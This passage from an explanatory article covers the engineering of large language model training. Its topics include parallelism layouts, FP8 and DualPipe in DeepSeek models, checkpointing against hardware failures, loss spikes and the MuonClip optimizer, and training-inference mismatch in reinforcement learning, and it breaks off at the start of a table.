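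Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. Only the 117-megabyte table crosses from one stage to the next, once forward and once back as a gradient, which a slow network can handle. The drawback is waiting. The last stage has nothing to do until the first text reaches it, and the first stage has to wait for gradients to return. Engineers shorten the wait by cutting the batch into m microbatches and sending them through one after another. Suppose each microbatch occupies each of the p stages for a time t, forward and backward together. A stage then does mt of useful work, but the whole step takes (m + p − 1)t, because the pipeline has to fill and drain. This gives

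idle share = (p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

In a pipeline with 16 stages and 64 microbatches, chips are idle 15/79 of the time, or 19 percent. With 256 microbatches this would fall to 5.5 percent, but that may require a larger batch, and models can learn less per token from very large batches. *K2-Horizon* reports halving the planned batch for its largest model from 67 to 34 million tokens after small-scale tests favoured smaller batches, though the gain on held-out text was at most 1.1 percent. It also reports deciding against a pipeline because, at that scale, the lost time would outweigh the memory savings.

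In a mixture-of-experts model, expert parallelism puts the experts in a layer on different chips. At every such layer, all the chips in the group send data to one another at once, first to deliver tokens to their experts and then to return the results. Some chips also get more work than others when their experts receive more tokens. In July 2026 Moonshot released MoonEP, a communication library that aims to eliminate this imbalance, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library*.

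For very long texts, engineers also use context parallelism, which splits the passage itself among chips. To compute attention, each chip then needs information about earlier tokens from the other chips. *K2-Horizon* did not use context parallelism when training on passages of 8,000 tokens, and used it for its largest model only at 512,000 tokens.

Three recent models show how differently teams combine these methods. Lockwood, in *Kimi K2.5*, quotes the layout for that model from Moonshot's report.

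| Model | Tensor | Pipeline | Expert | Sharded state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | 16 stages | 64 chips | optimizer data |
| Kimi K2.5 | none listed | 16 stages | 16 chips | optimizer data |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 8 chips | none | 8 chips | everything |

K2-Horizon keeps its expert traffic within a single server, while DeepSeek-V3 spreads it across eight. Which layout is better depends on the model's shape, the batch and the network.

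Memory limits can determine how engineers divide a model among chips. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes how engineers divided GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, among 32 chips for later-stage training. They needed tensor parallelism because the parameters outside the experts otherwise exceeded a chip's memory before training began. They also split the model's 78 layers into stages of 18, 20, 20 and 20, because some attention layers reuse an earlier layer's selection of which tokens to attend to, and every stage had to begin with a layer that makes its own selection. An attention design that seems efficient in theory can therefore restrict how engineers divide the model.

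### Hiding communication and using smaller numbers

DeepSeek trained V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. With the model's experts spread over eight servers, communication took about as long as computation, so doing one after the other would have left the chips idle about half the time.

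DeepSeek's engineers solved this with a schedule they call DualPipe. It works on two microbatches at once, one going forward and one going back:

1. Divide each microbatch's work in a layer into attention, sending tokens to experts, computing the experts, and returning the results.
2. Pair the forward work of one microbatch with the backward work of the other.
3. While one microbatch's tokens are travelling, compute attention or experts for the other.
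4. Reserve some of the chip's processing units for communication, so that sending and computing can go on together. DeepSeek needed 20 of 132.

The engineers also changed the model to suit the network. They limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once per server, then reaches its experts over the faster links inside the server. Without adding communication overhead, each token could have used up to 13 experts instead of the 8 that DeepSeek chose.

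DualPipe also reduces the pipeline's idle time. Suppose a forward pass through a stage takes 1 unit of time, a backward pass takes 2, half of which is spent computing the parameters' gradients, and a forward and backward pass that overlap take 3 together. With 16 stages, the simple schedule leaves each chip idle for 45 units per step, and DeepSeek's formula gives 14 for DualPipe. An earlier schedule called ZB1P would leave each chip idle for 15, so on these assumptions nearly all of DualPipe's advantage over ZB1P comes from hiding communication.

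The schedule feeds microbatches into both ends of the pipeline, so it needs two copies of the parameters. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), other researchers later showed that this two-way arrangement was unnecessary.

DeepSeek's other major saving came from doing most matrix multiplications in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which theoretically doubles their speed. The 8-bit format, FP8, can represent few values, so software first rescales each table to make its largest entry fit. A single outlier can therefore make the other entries too small to represent accurately. In a common version of FP8, the largest value is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. If a table contains an entry of 1,000, every entry is divided by about 2.2, and an entry of 0.002 rounds to zero. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 activations its own scale, so an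 outlier affects only the other 127 in its group. It did the same for each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

They also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2 percent. To correct it, they moved the running total to more precise 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 terms. They left some sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the expert router, in higher precision throughout.

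DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models, each for about a trillion tokens, and the 8-bit loss always stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit loss. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, the scaling formula in the previous section gives a total loss of about 1.88, and 0.25 percent of that is 0.0047. About 18 percent more computation would make up the difference, so 8-bit training is worthwhile if it speeds up the run by more than 18 percent, assuming the error does not grow with scale. This is stronger evidence than most training reports contain, because DeepSeek changed one piece of engineering and measured the effect on loss.

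### What the 2026 reports add

DeepSeek's next major model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. Its engineers divided the experts into small groups and wrote a single GPU routine that handles all of them in "waves". While the chip computes one wave, the tokens for the next arrive and the results of the previous one leave. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the condition under which this hides all the communication:

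chip speed / network speed ≤ arithmetic per token / bytes sent per token

Sending one token to one expert and back takes 3h bytes, where h is the number of values that represent the token, because the outward trip uses 1-byte numbers and the return trip uses 2-byte numbers. The expert performs 6hd FLOP, where d is its internal width. The ratio of computation to communication is therefore 6hd/3h = 2d, or 6,144 FLOP per byte for this model. At that ratio, a chip working at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need a network speed of 163 gigabytes per second. A faster network would gain nothing, so DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for this balance between computing speed and bandwidth instead of adding as much bandwidth as they can.

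The routine reportedly runs 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. Those gains are for inference, which is running a finished model, so we can't tell from them how much faster pretraining became.

DeepSeek's engineers also made training deterministic, so that repeating a step gives the same bits. This isn't normally guaranteed, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Thousands of processing units finish in a slightly different order each time, so the gradients differ slightly too. The engineers gave each unit its own place to store partial sums, then added these in a fixed order. If a step looks strange, an engineer can now repeat it to look for the cause.

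New model designs also created engineering work. DeepSeek-V4's attention compresses several neighbouring tokens into one entry, but context parallelism may put those neighbours on different chips. Each chip therefore has to send its last few tokens to the next one before compression. The engineers also extended automatic differentiation so that a developer can mark any stored value for recomputation, and the software finds the smallest set of operations that will reproduce it in the backward pass. Previously, developers had to recompute whole modules or write the backward pass by hand.

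### Failures and checkpoints

A training run normally needs every chip to work at once, so a single fault can stop the whole cluster. The usual example is Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a review of such incidents, reports that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one every 3.1 hours. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. If chips in a larger cluster fail at the same rate, 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every 30 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip cluster, cites the same estimate.

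To limit the damage, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which they can resume. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Let S be the time a save takes, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving takes up a fraction S/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which is a fraction T/(2M). The total loss is

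S/T + T/(2M)

The derivative with respect to T is −S/T² + 1/(2M). Setting it to zero gives

best interval = √(2SM)

and putting that back into the total gives a minimum loss of √(2S/M).

Suppose training has to pause for one minute for each save.

| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 186 minutes | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 26% |

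The formula becomes less accurate as the loss grows, but it shows why fast saving matters. The loss depends only on the ratio of save time to time between failures, so the larger cluster must save about six times as fast to match the smaller one's loss. With ten-second saves, it would checkpoint every 3.2 minutes and also lose about 10 percent.

Restarting takes time too. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 98,000 chips took up to 10 minutes, even with spare machines available. Connecting the chips to one another took 17 seconds at 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds at 98,000. With one failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute stall leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time. Their calculation doesn't subtract the work lost since the last checkpoint, so the true figure would be lower.

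That failure rate is surprisingly high. The same engineers report 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day for a job on about 32,000 chips. With the usual eight chips per server, the same rate at 100,000 chips would mean a failure every 50 minutes, not every 18. Larger clusters may fail more often per chip, perhaps because they add network equipment and newer software. But the paper describes the 18-minute figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another, so it is hard to know how much to infer from the difference.

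When a chip fails, Meta takes only the copy of the model that contains it offline instead of restarting everything, and the other copies keep training. The repaired copy fetches the current parameters from the others, contributes a gradient of zero to its first exchange, and is then back in step. This reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80 percent. Meta timed recovery on about 98,000 chips but tested the effect on the model's accuracy with only 256 and extrapolated from there.

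| Run | Chips | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, full restarts | about 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, partial restarts | about 100,000 | 80% |

The ByteDance figure comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, which also lists 38,236 explicit failures over the same three months. That averages one failure every three and a half minutes, which is hard to reconcile with 97 percent, so the count probably includes other jobs.

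Estimates based on component lifetimes can also mislead. *MCCL* (2026), which presents software for communication between chips, cites a calculation that network link failures alone would stop a 100,000-chip job within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. The arithmetic is right, but the same assumption gives about 17 link failures a day at 32,000 chips. Meta's job had roughly nine interruptions a day from all causes, and Meta attributed only 5.3 percent of them to switches and cables. Either the links last much longer than five years or most link failures don't stop a run.

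Some faults slow a run without stopping it. The other chips wait for the slowest one, so one overloaded link can hold up thousands of chips. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to measurements cited in *MCCL*. *Mycroft* (2025) describes other cases in which an exchange of data hangs without raising an alarm, and the chips sit idle until somebody notices. Meta's engineers built a tool that works out which chip the others are waiting for. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate faults, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time.

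### Errors that leave the run going

Some bugs don't crash a training run, which makes them harder to notice. In 2025 a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The loss fell normally, but test scores were worse than those of the team's smaller, older model at the same stage. After about a trillion tokens, the team found a bug in its tensor parallelism, which splits matrices across a group of chips. Every chip in a group used the same random seed to set its initial parameters, so pieces of a matrix started out identical when they should have been different.

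Two units with identical incoming and outgoing parameters compute the same value and receive the same gradient, so training alone can't make them differ, and the model wastes part of its capacity. The team fixed the bug and restarted from the beginning, discarding its training on about 9 percent of the tokens planned for the whole run. It noticed the problem only because it had kept intermediate test scores from an earlier model. A laboratory without such a baseline might have finished the run and blamed the design or the data.

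Faulty hardware can have a similar effect. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. These counts can include only detected corruption.

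Salpekar and colleagues give the best account of how engineers track down silent corruption. Together with related numerical errors, it caused 37 interruptions in their 32,000-chip job, all from seven servers. Finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers identified the server holding those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They now also run the same deterministic training steps repeatedly on suspect servers and look for differing results. This requires switching off some of the optimizations that make training fast.

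### Loss spikes and an optimizer that prevents some of them

The loss can also jump suddenly when the code and hardware are working, and it may or may not recover. *K2-Horizon*'s developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually responded to a spike by returning to the latest one. For their largest model, they had to go back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens.

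The loss once jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. Automatic software resumed the run from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again in almost the same place. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed there. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, but more spikes followed. At step 200,500 the software restarted the run more than forty times before a rollback of another 500 steps allowed it to continue. The developers deliberately allowed the repeated restarts because repeated failure at one step is a sign that the checkpoint itself may be at fault.

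Bad text in the batch can't fully explain the spikes. The developers trained their 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models on the same batches in the same order, but the smaller model had 509 spikes and the larger one had 105.

DeepSeek's engineers also found that rollbacks didn't stop spikes from returning. They traced V4's spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One remedy was to choose each token's experts with slightly older parameters than the rest of the model used. This adds about 20 percent to training time, so the software switches it on only after a spike. The other remedy was to cap certain values inside the experts at 10. Both worked, but the engineers write that they don't fully understand why.

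Moonshot prevented a different kind of instability in Kimi K2. It used an optimizer called Muon instead of the standard Adam. Adam adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon considers a whole matrix of updates together. Such a matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. Muon makes the stretch factors nearly equal, so the weaker directions also get a substantial update. An exact calculation would be slow, so it repeats a few matrix multiplications. In the last steps of DeepSeek-V4's version, each factor s becomes

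2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

A factor of 0.9 becomes 1.002 in one step. Moonshot had found in earlier experiments that models learn substantially more with Muon than with Adam from the same data and computation.

But Muon caused trouble at scale. In a trial with 9 billion active parameters, the scores that attention feeds into softmax rose above 1,000. Differences that large put practically all the weight on a single token, and they often lead to loss spikes. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a fix called QK-Clip, which together with Muon makes up MuonClip. Each score comes from multiplying a query by a key, and each of these comes from its own parameter matrix. In the simplest case the fix works like this:

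1. After each update, look up the largest score S that an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) has just produced.
2. If S is above 100, calculate γ = 100/S.
3. Multiply both the query matrix and the key matrix by √γ, which multiplies their scores by γ.

If the largest score was 400, γ is 0.25 and both matrices shrink by half. The same input would then give a score of 100. The forward pass has already computed the largest score, so the check adds little computation. The rescaling affects only the few heads that have the problem.

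Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The largest scores stayed at the cap early in training, then fell below it without intervention after about 30 percent of the run. This is good evidence that the fix controlled the scores, but weaker evidence that the full run would have failed without it, because Moonshot tried Muon without the cap only on the smaller model.

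MuonClip is an algorithm because it changes how the model learns, but engineering determined much of its form. A common alternative to QK-Clip is to normalize the queries and keys. However, Kimi K2 stores its keys in compressed form to save memory when serving users, so the full keys are never available during serving. DeepSeek-V4 has a different kind of attention that allows normalization, and its developers used Muon without QK-Clip.

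Muon also needed new software for the cluster because it works on whole matrices, which sharding normally splits wherever convenient. DeepSeek's engineers had to assign complete matrices to chips and balance the load, which increased the memory needed for some of the stored data by up to 10 percent. Without that work, a laboratory could not use Muon efficiently, even if it knew that models learn faster with it.

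### How far training reports support the case for engineering

These reports are strong evidence that the engineering is necessary. Readers can see without a second training run for comparison that a trillion parameters don't fit on one chip, or that a cluster that spends 10 of every 18 minutes restarting wastes most of its time. The reports are also reliable evidence about particular bugs, since developers have little reason to invent bugs that would embarrass them.

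It is much harder to tell how much of a model's capability came from engineering. Before post-training, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model beats DeepSeek-V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests, using 13 billion parameters per token to V3.2's 37 billion. But DeepSeek changed the attention, the optimizer, the data and the training software. It did not train a version with the old software and everything else new, which would be very expensive at this scale.

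Accounts of Kimi K3 differ on what made its training more efficient. Moonshot says the training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, measured by improvement per unit of computation. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot attributes this to two new architectural components, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. Open Source For You also calls the MoonEP library a key component in the gain. In Dao's identity, though, a communication library should mostly raise FLOP per dollar, not capability per FLOP.

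Developers also have more reason to write about successful runs, and failed projects may never produce a report. Even successful projects usually publish only the loss curve of the run that became the final model. *K2-Horizon* also counts the loss spikes on discarded branches. Its largest model had 267 spikes in the first half of pretraining, 83 of which appear in the final curve.

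## Evidence from reinforcement learning systems

A full pretraining run costs too much to repeat with one component changed. Reinforcement learning runs are often much smaller, so researchers can compare two that differ only in their software.

### The training loop

One round of reinforcement learning usually goes like this:

1. A program called the generator runs the current model on a batch of tasks and produces several rollouts for each task.
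2. A grader scores every rollout. It might compare the final answer with the correct one, run tests on some code, or ask another model for a judgement.
3. The software subtracts the average score for the task from each rollout's score. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
4. Another program, the trainer, computes the gradient that would make each token of a rollout more likely, multiplies it by the advantage, and updates the weights (the model's parameters).
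5. The trainer sends the new weights to the generator.

If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each score gives each success an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25, so the update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, works this way and limits how far one batch can move the probabilities.

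Two engineers describe a large system of this kind in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5 using infrastructure from Fireworks. Each rollout is a whole coding session of perhaps 50 turns, in which the model calls tools and writes code, and takes five to ten minutes or longer. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks says that half the capacity sits idle if the trainer waits for the rollouts and the generators then wait for the trainer.

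Generators waste more time when rollouts vary in duration. Suppose 100 rollouts run in parallel, and 99 take 5 minutes while one takes 20. If no new rollouts start until the last one finishes, the generators are busy for 515 of the 2,000 available minutes, or about 26 percent.

Asynchronous training fills these gaps. The generators keep starting new rollouts with the latest weights they have, and the trainer uses finished ones as they arrive. But a rollout may then come from a model several updates old. Dzhulgakov thinks this loses perhaps a few percent, much less than leaving chips idle would. He gave no measurement, and his company sells the infrastructure.

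The generators also need fresh weights quickly. Composer 2's weights take up about a terabyte, the trainer produced a new set every 5 to 15 minutes, and the generators ran on four clusters around the world. Since only some of the weights change in each step, the engineers sent a compressed list of changes, about a twentieth the size of the full set. The list usually arrived in under a minute, and the generators paused for about 30 seconds to load it. The team could therefore borrow chips from Cursor's public service when demand was low.

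Federico Cassano of Cursor argues that generating rollouts doesn't inherently take more computation than training on them, contrary to common belief. Training takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, so an ideal generator would need about a third as many chips as the trainer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 64 chips for generation and 16 for training. If both groups of chips stayed busy, each generator chip did about a twelfth as much useful arithmetic as each trainer chip, so better generation software could greatly reduce the number of chips needed.

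### Attempts that last for days

Long rollouts are also harder to recover after a hardware failure. In the 2025 interview published by AI Engineer, Brockman said this hardly matters when rollouts take 30 seconds, but that engineers have to think about saving the state of rollouts that take days. The language model's part of that state is explicit, so software can store it, much as it stores a pretraining checkpoint. The tools the model is using may have their own state, which nobody can restore.

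If an agent changes a record in an outside database and the chip fails an hour later, restoring the model to its earlier state doesn't undo the change, so the model continues from a situation that no longer exists. Brockman, speaking generally and not about a particular run, added that restarting may be fine, apart from "some little wiggle in your graph". But dropping the interrupted attempts would tend to leave short ones, because longer attempts are more likely to be interrupted.

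### The cost of outdated rollouts

A small delay seems to do little harm. Khatri and colleagues limited how many updates the trainer could get ahead of the generators, and found that limits of four and eight worked equally well.

A long delay in updating the generator's weights can ruin training. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on Countdown, a number puzzle. With up-to-date rollouts, its accuracy rose from 8.2 to 46.5 percent in 40 updates. When the generator kept its original weights throughout, the same basic method reduced accuracy to 0.2 percent. With the best corrections, accuracy reached about 32 percent. Because the delay was extreme and the model tiny, these results are weak evidence of how much a delay of a few updates would harm a large model.

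### The same weights, different probabilities

Even with no delay, the generator and the trainer can compute different probabilities for the same token. Floating-point sums depend on the order of their terms, and the two programs add in different orders because the generator produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes all the tokens of the finished text together.

The same program can also produce different outputs from the same input. The article *The Unseen Variable* reports that in September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to generate 1,000 completions of one prompt and got 80 different ones. The temperature was set to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, so all 1,000 completions would be expected to be identical.

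This happens mainly because the number of other users changes. A server processes requests in batches, the batch size varies with demand, and the fastest way to split up a sum depends on the batch size. Many people assume the cause is the unpredictable order in which a chip's processing units finish, but Willison (2025) quotes the company's finding that a typical forward pass contains no operation that would have this effect.

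Thinking Machines wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions came out identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a job took 42 seconds with these routines, about 62 percent longer than the 26 seconds it had taken before. Soon afterwards, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that the same approach slowed SGLang by an average of 34 percent.

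Even if a generator always computes the same result for the same input, that result can differ from the trainer's. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models. Dzhulgakov gives the example of a router that picks 8 experts out of 384 for each token. A difference in the fifth decimal place can make the generator use expert seven while the trainer uses expert nine, so the trainer updates an expert that was not used to generate the answer. In a fix called router replay, the generator records which experts it used and the trainer uses the same ones.

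### How small errors add up

The probability of a rollout is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum. Suppose the two programs disagree about each token's log-probability by a random error with a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.01. If the errors are independent, many cancel, and over N tokens the total has a typical size of

0.01 × √N

For 10,000 tokens this is 1. The probabilities that the two programs compute for the whole rollout then typically differ by a factor of e¹, or about 2.7, in either direction. For 100 tokens the factor is only about 1.1, and for 40,000 it is 7.4. Real errors are less regular, with most tokens matching closely and a few far off.

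The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each rollout's contribution by p/q, where p is the probability the trainer gives the rollout and q is the probability the generator gave it. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the generator picks each half the time, while the trainer gives the right one a probability of 0.6. The right answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and the wrong one 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0, the weighted average score is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, the same as the average under the trainer's own probabilities.

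This correction is right on average but can be very noisy, because a few rollouts may get most of the weight. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, N weighted rollouts carry about as much information as N·e^(−σ²) equally weighted ones. At σ = 1, as in the 10,000-token example, 512 rollouts are equivalent to about 188 equally weighted ones, and at σ = 2 to about 9.

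Developers therefore usually cap large weights or discard the rollouts that have them, and many weight each token separately instead of the whole rollout. These methods reduce the noise but leave some of the error uncorrected.

### Attempts to remove the mismatch

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tried to remove the cause of the mismatch. Most developers train with a 16-bit format called BF16. FP16, an older 16-bit format, uses three more bits for precision and three fewer for range. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.001 in FP16. But FP16 can't represent anything much above 65,000, which made BF16 easier to use in pretraining. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole rollouts about 24 times smaller.

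Qi and colleagues tested the effect on learning using 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. Where the table gives two figures, each comes from a different training framework.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
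| GRPO | BF16 | 73% and 84% | collapsed |
| GRPO, weights per token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | collapsed |
| GRPO, weights per rollout | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Simple policy gradient with weights | FP16 | 99% | stable |

With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Much of the more complicated algorithms' apparent advantage had come from handling rounding errors better.

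Zhang, Li and colleagues soon challenged this result in *Beyond Precision* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which collapsed in FP16 much as it did in BF16. Per-token capping was the only weighting method in their comparison that prevented a collapse, though it had failed for Qi and colleagues. Reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, tenfold suppressed the mismatch. They concluded that the mismatch grows as training moves the model into regions where rounding errors have larger effects. They propose halving the learning rate at regular intervals after a sudden rise in the length of the model's answers, which they treat as a warning sign.

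A later experiment isolated the mismatch better. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. Its developers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts twice with the same simple algorithm, once with VeXact and once with a standard generator. With the standard generator, the score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, reached 0.293 and then fell to 0.067. With VeXact, it rose to 0.534. The learning rate was the same in both runs, so the mismatch caused the collapse, though Zhang and colleagues may still be right that smaller updates can prevent it.

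The VeXact team also found that combining two existing corrections, capping per-token weights and rejecting rollouts with a large total mismatch, came close to the exact version for a smaller model. The team had the exact run to compare with, but developers without one have to find suitable limits by trial and error.

More recent fixes treat different disagreements differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the same underlying disagreement changes the weight of an uncertain token a lot and that of a confident token very little. They therefore cap each weight at

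1 + λ(1 − p)

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, a token with probability 0.2 can have a weight of up to 1.8, and one with probability 0.95 only 1.05. This gave the best average on five mathematics tests for all three mixture-of-experts models they tried.

Li and colleagues separate the effects of rounding errors and delay. In their 40-update runs, the rounding errors stayed roughly constant, while the effect of delay compounded because a biased update makes the next rollouts more outdated. Subtracting the average change that the mismatch causes in the update restored the full 46.5 percent accuracy with an 8-bit generator, but reached only 12.2 percent with outdated rollouts. The roughly constant rounding errors seem to contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, but their model collapsed at around update 300, long after these runs ended.

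### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Khatri and colleagues carried out the largest public comparison of reinforcement learning methods, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. To each run they fitted the curve

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

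R₀ is the starting pass rate and C is the computation so far, in GPU-hours. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited computation. M is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

The final recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, with B = 1.92 and M = 2,542. By this formula, it reaches 90 percent of its possible gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and 97 percent after 16,000. Beyond that, a more efficient method helps little unless it also has a higher ceiling.

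The first experiments changed one thing at a time in a basic recipe, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. The largest engineering effect came from computing the model's last layer in 32-bit numbers in both programs, which reduces the mismatch between them. A newer loss function, which caps the importance weights, also raised the performance ceiling considerably. Different ways of averaging the loss or scaling the advantages mostly affected efficiency. Later, longer runs tested changes of scale.

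| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit last layer, basic recipe | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

They then did the reverse, removing one component at a time from the complete recipe and training for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version ended with nearly the same ceiling, within the margin of 0.02 that they estimated from three identical runs. The 32-bit layer and the newer loss function had each seemed to raise the ceiling on their own, but removing either one while keeping the other made little difference, probably because both limit the damage from mismatch. The 32-bit layer still helped the larger mixture of experts, where mismatch tends to be worse.

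The ceiling of 0.52 is also less certain than it looks. The basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so nobody saw it level off there. The longer forecasts are better supported, because a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the method of asynchronous training affects the ceiling. They compared two versions. In one, the generators produce a large batch and the trainer makes several updates from it. In the other, called PipelineRL, the generators receive new weights immediately, even halfway through a rollout. In the main text, they report that the ceilings are similar and that PipelineRL is more efficient because chips spend less time idle. In an appendix, they state that the choice also changes the ceiling, because PipelineRL's rollouts are fresher. Switching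 the complete recipe back to the older, large-batch version left the ceiling within the margin of error, which supports the main text's account.

The 2026 experiments partly support the finding about precision. The VeXact runs, which used a larger model than the one Khatri and colleagues mostly used, confirm that numerical disagreement alone can determine how good a model becomes. But Zhang and colleagues observed a collapse with FP16, which shows that more precise numbers don't always suffice.

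### Capability gains or removed obstacles

The VeXact comparison is unusually clean evidence that engineering can affect capability, because only the generator's software differed. The final score was 0.067 with the standard software and 0.534 with VeXact. But the gain came from removing an obstacle to a known method. The algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and assumes that the rollouts come from the model in training, an assumption the standard software had silently violated. This kind of improvement can go no further once the generation and training programs match exactly, and algorithmic corrections can achieve much of the same effect.

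Asynchronous training mainly increases training speed. Khatri and colleagues measured computation in GPU-hours, which include the time chips sit idle. Had they counted FLOP instead, the part of PipelineRL's advantage that comes from less idle time would have disappeared, although the training would have been the same.

Generation speed can still affect which performance ceiling a laboratory reaches. Training with 32,000-token rollouts had a higher ceiling than training with shorter ones, but it took 11,272 GPU-hours to achieve half of its possible gain, compared with 2,542 for the shorter rollouts. A team with slow generators and a fixed budget might reasonably choose the shorter rollouts and end up with a weaker model, even if it knew that longer ones were better.

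## Controlled experiments on where training efficiency comes from

Controlled experiments on pretraining mostly change the training method and keep the software fixed, the reverse of the reinforcement learning experiments. Researchers use models small enough to train in hours, count the arithmetic operations used in training, and express the result as a compute-equivalent gain.

### Measuring a method by the computation it saves

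Suppose an old method reaches a loss of 3.0 after 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a new one reaches it after 2 × 10¹⁸. The compute-equivalent gain at that loss is 3. If both runs continue to a loss of 2.8, and the old method reaches it after 50 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the new one after 10 × 10¹⁸, the gain at that loss is 5.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the efficiency gain from a new training method as a function f, such that a model trained with the old method and computation C matches a model trained with the new method and computation C/f(C). If f is constant, one small experiment is enough to measure it. If f changes with C, the method is a scale-dependent innovation, and the gain measured on a small model will be wrong for a large one.

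Because the measure counts FLOP, FlashAttention would show no gain at all.

### What single components contribute

Gundlach and colleagues began with a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time, usually with an older alternative, then retuned the learning rate and compared how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Replaced with | Gain |
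|---|---|---|
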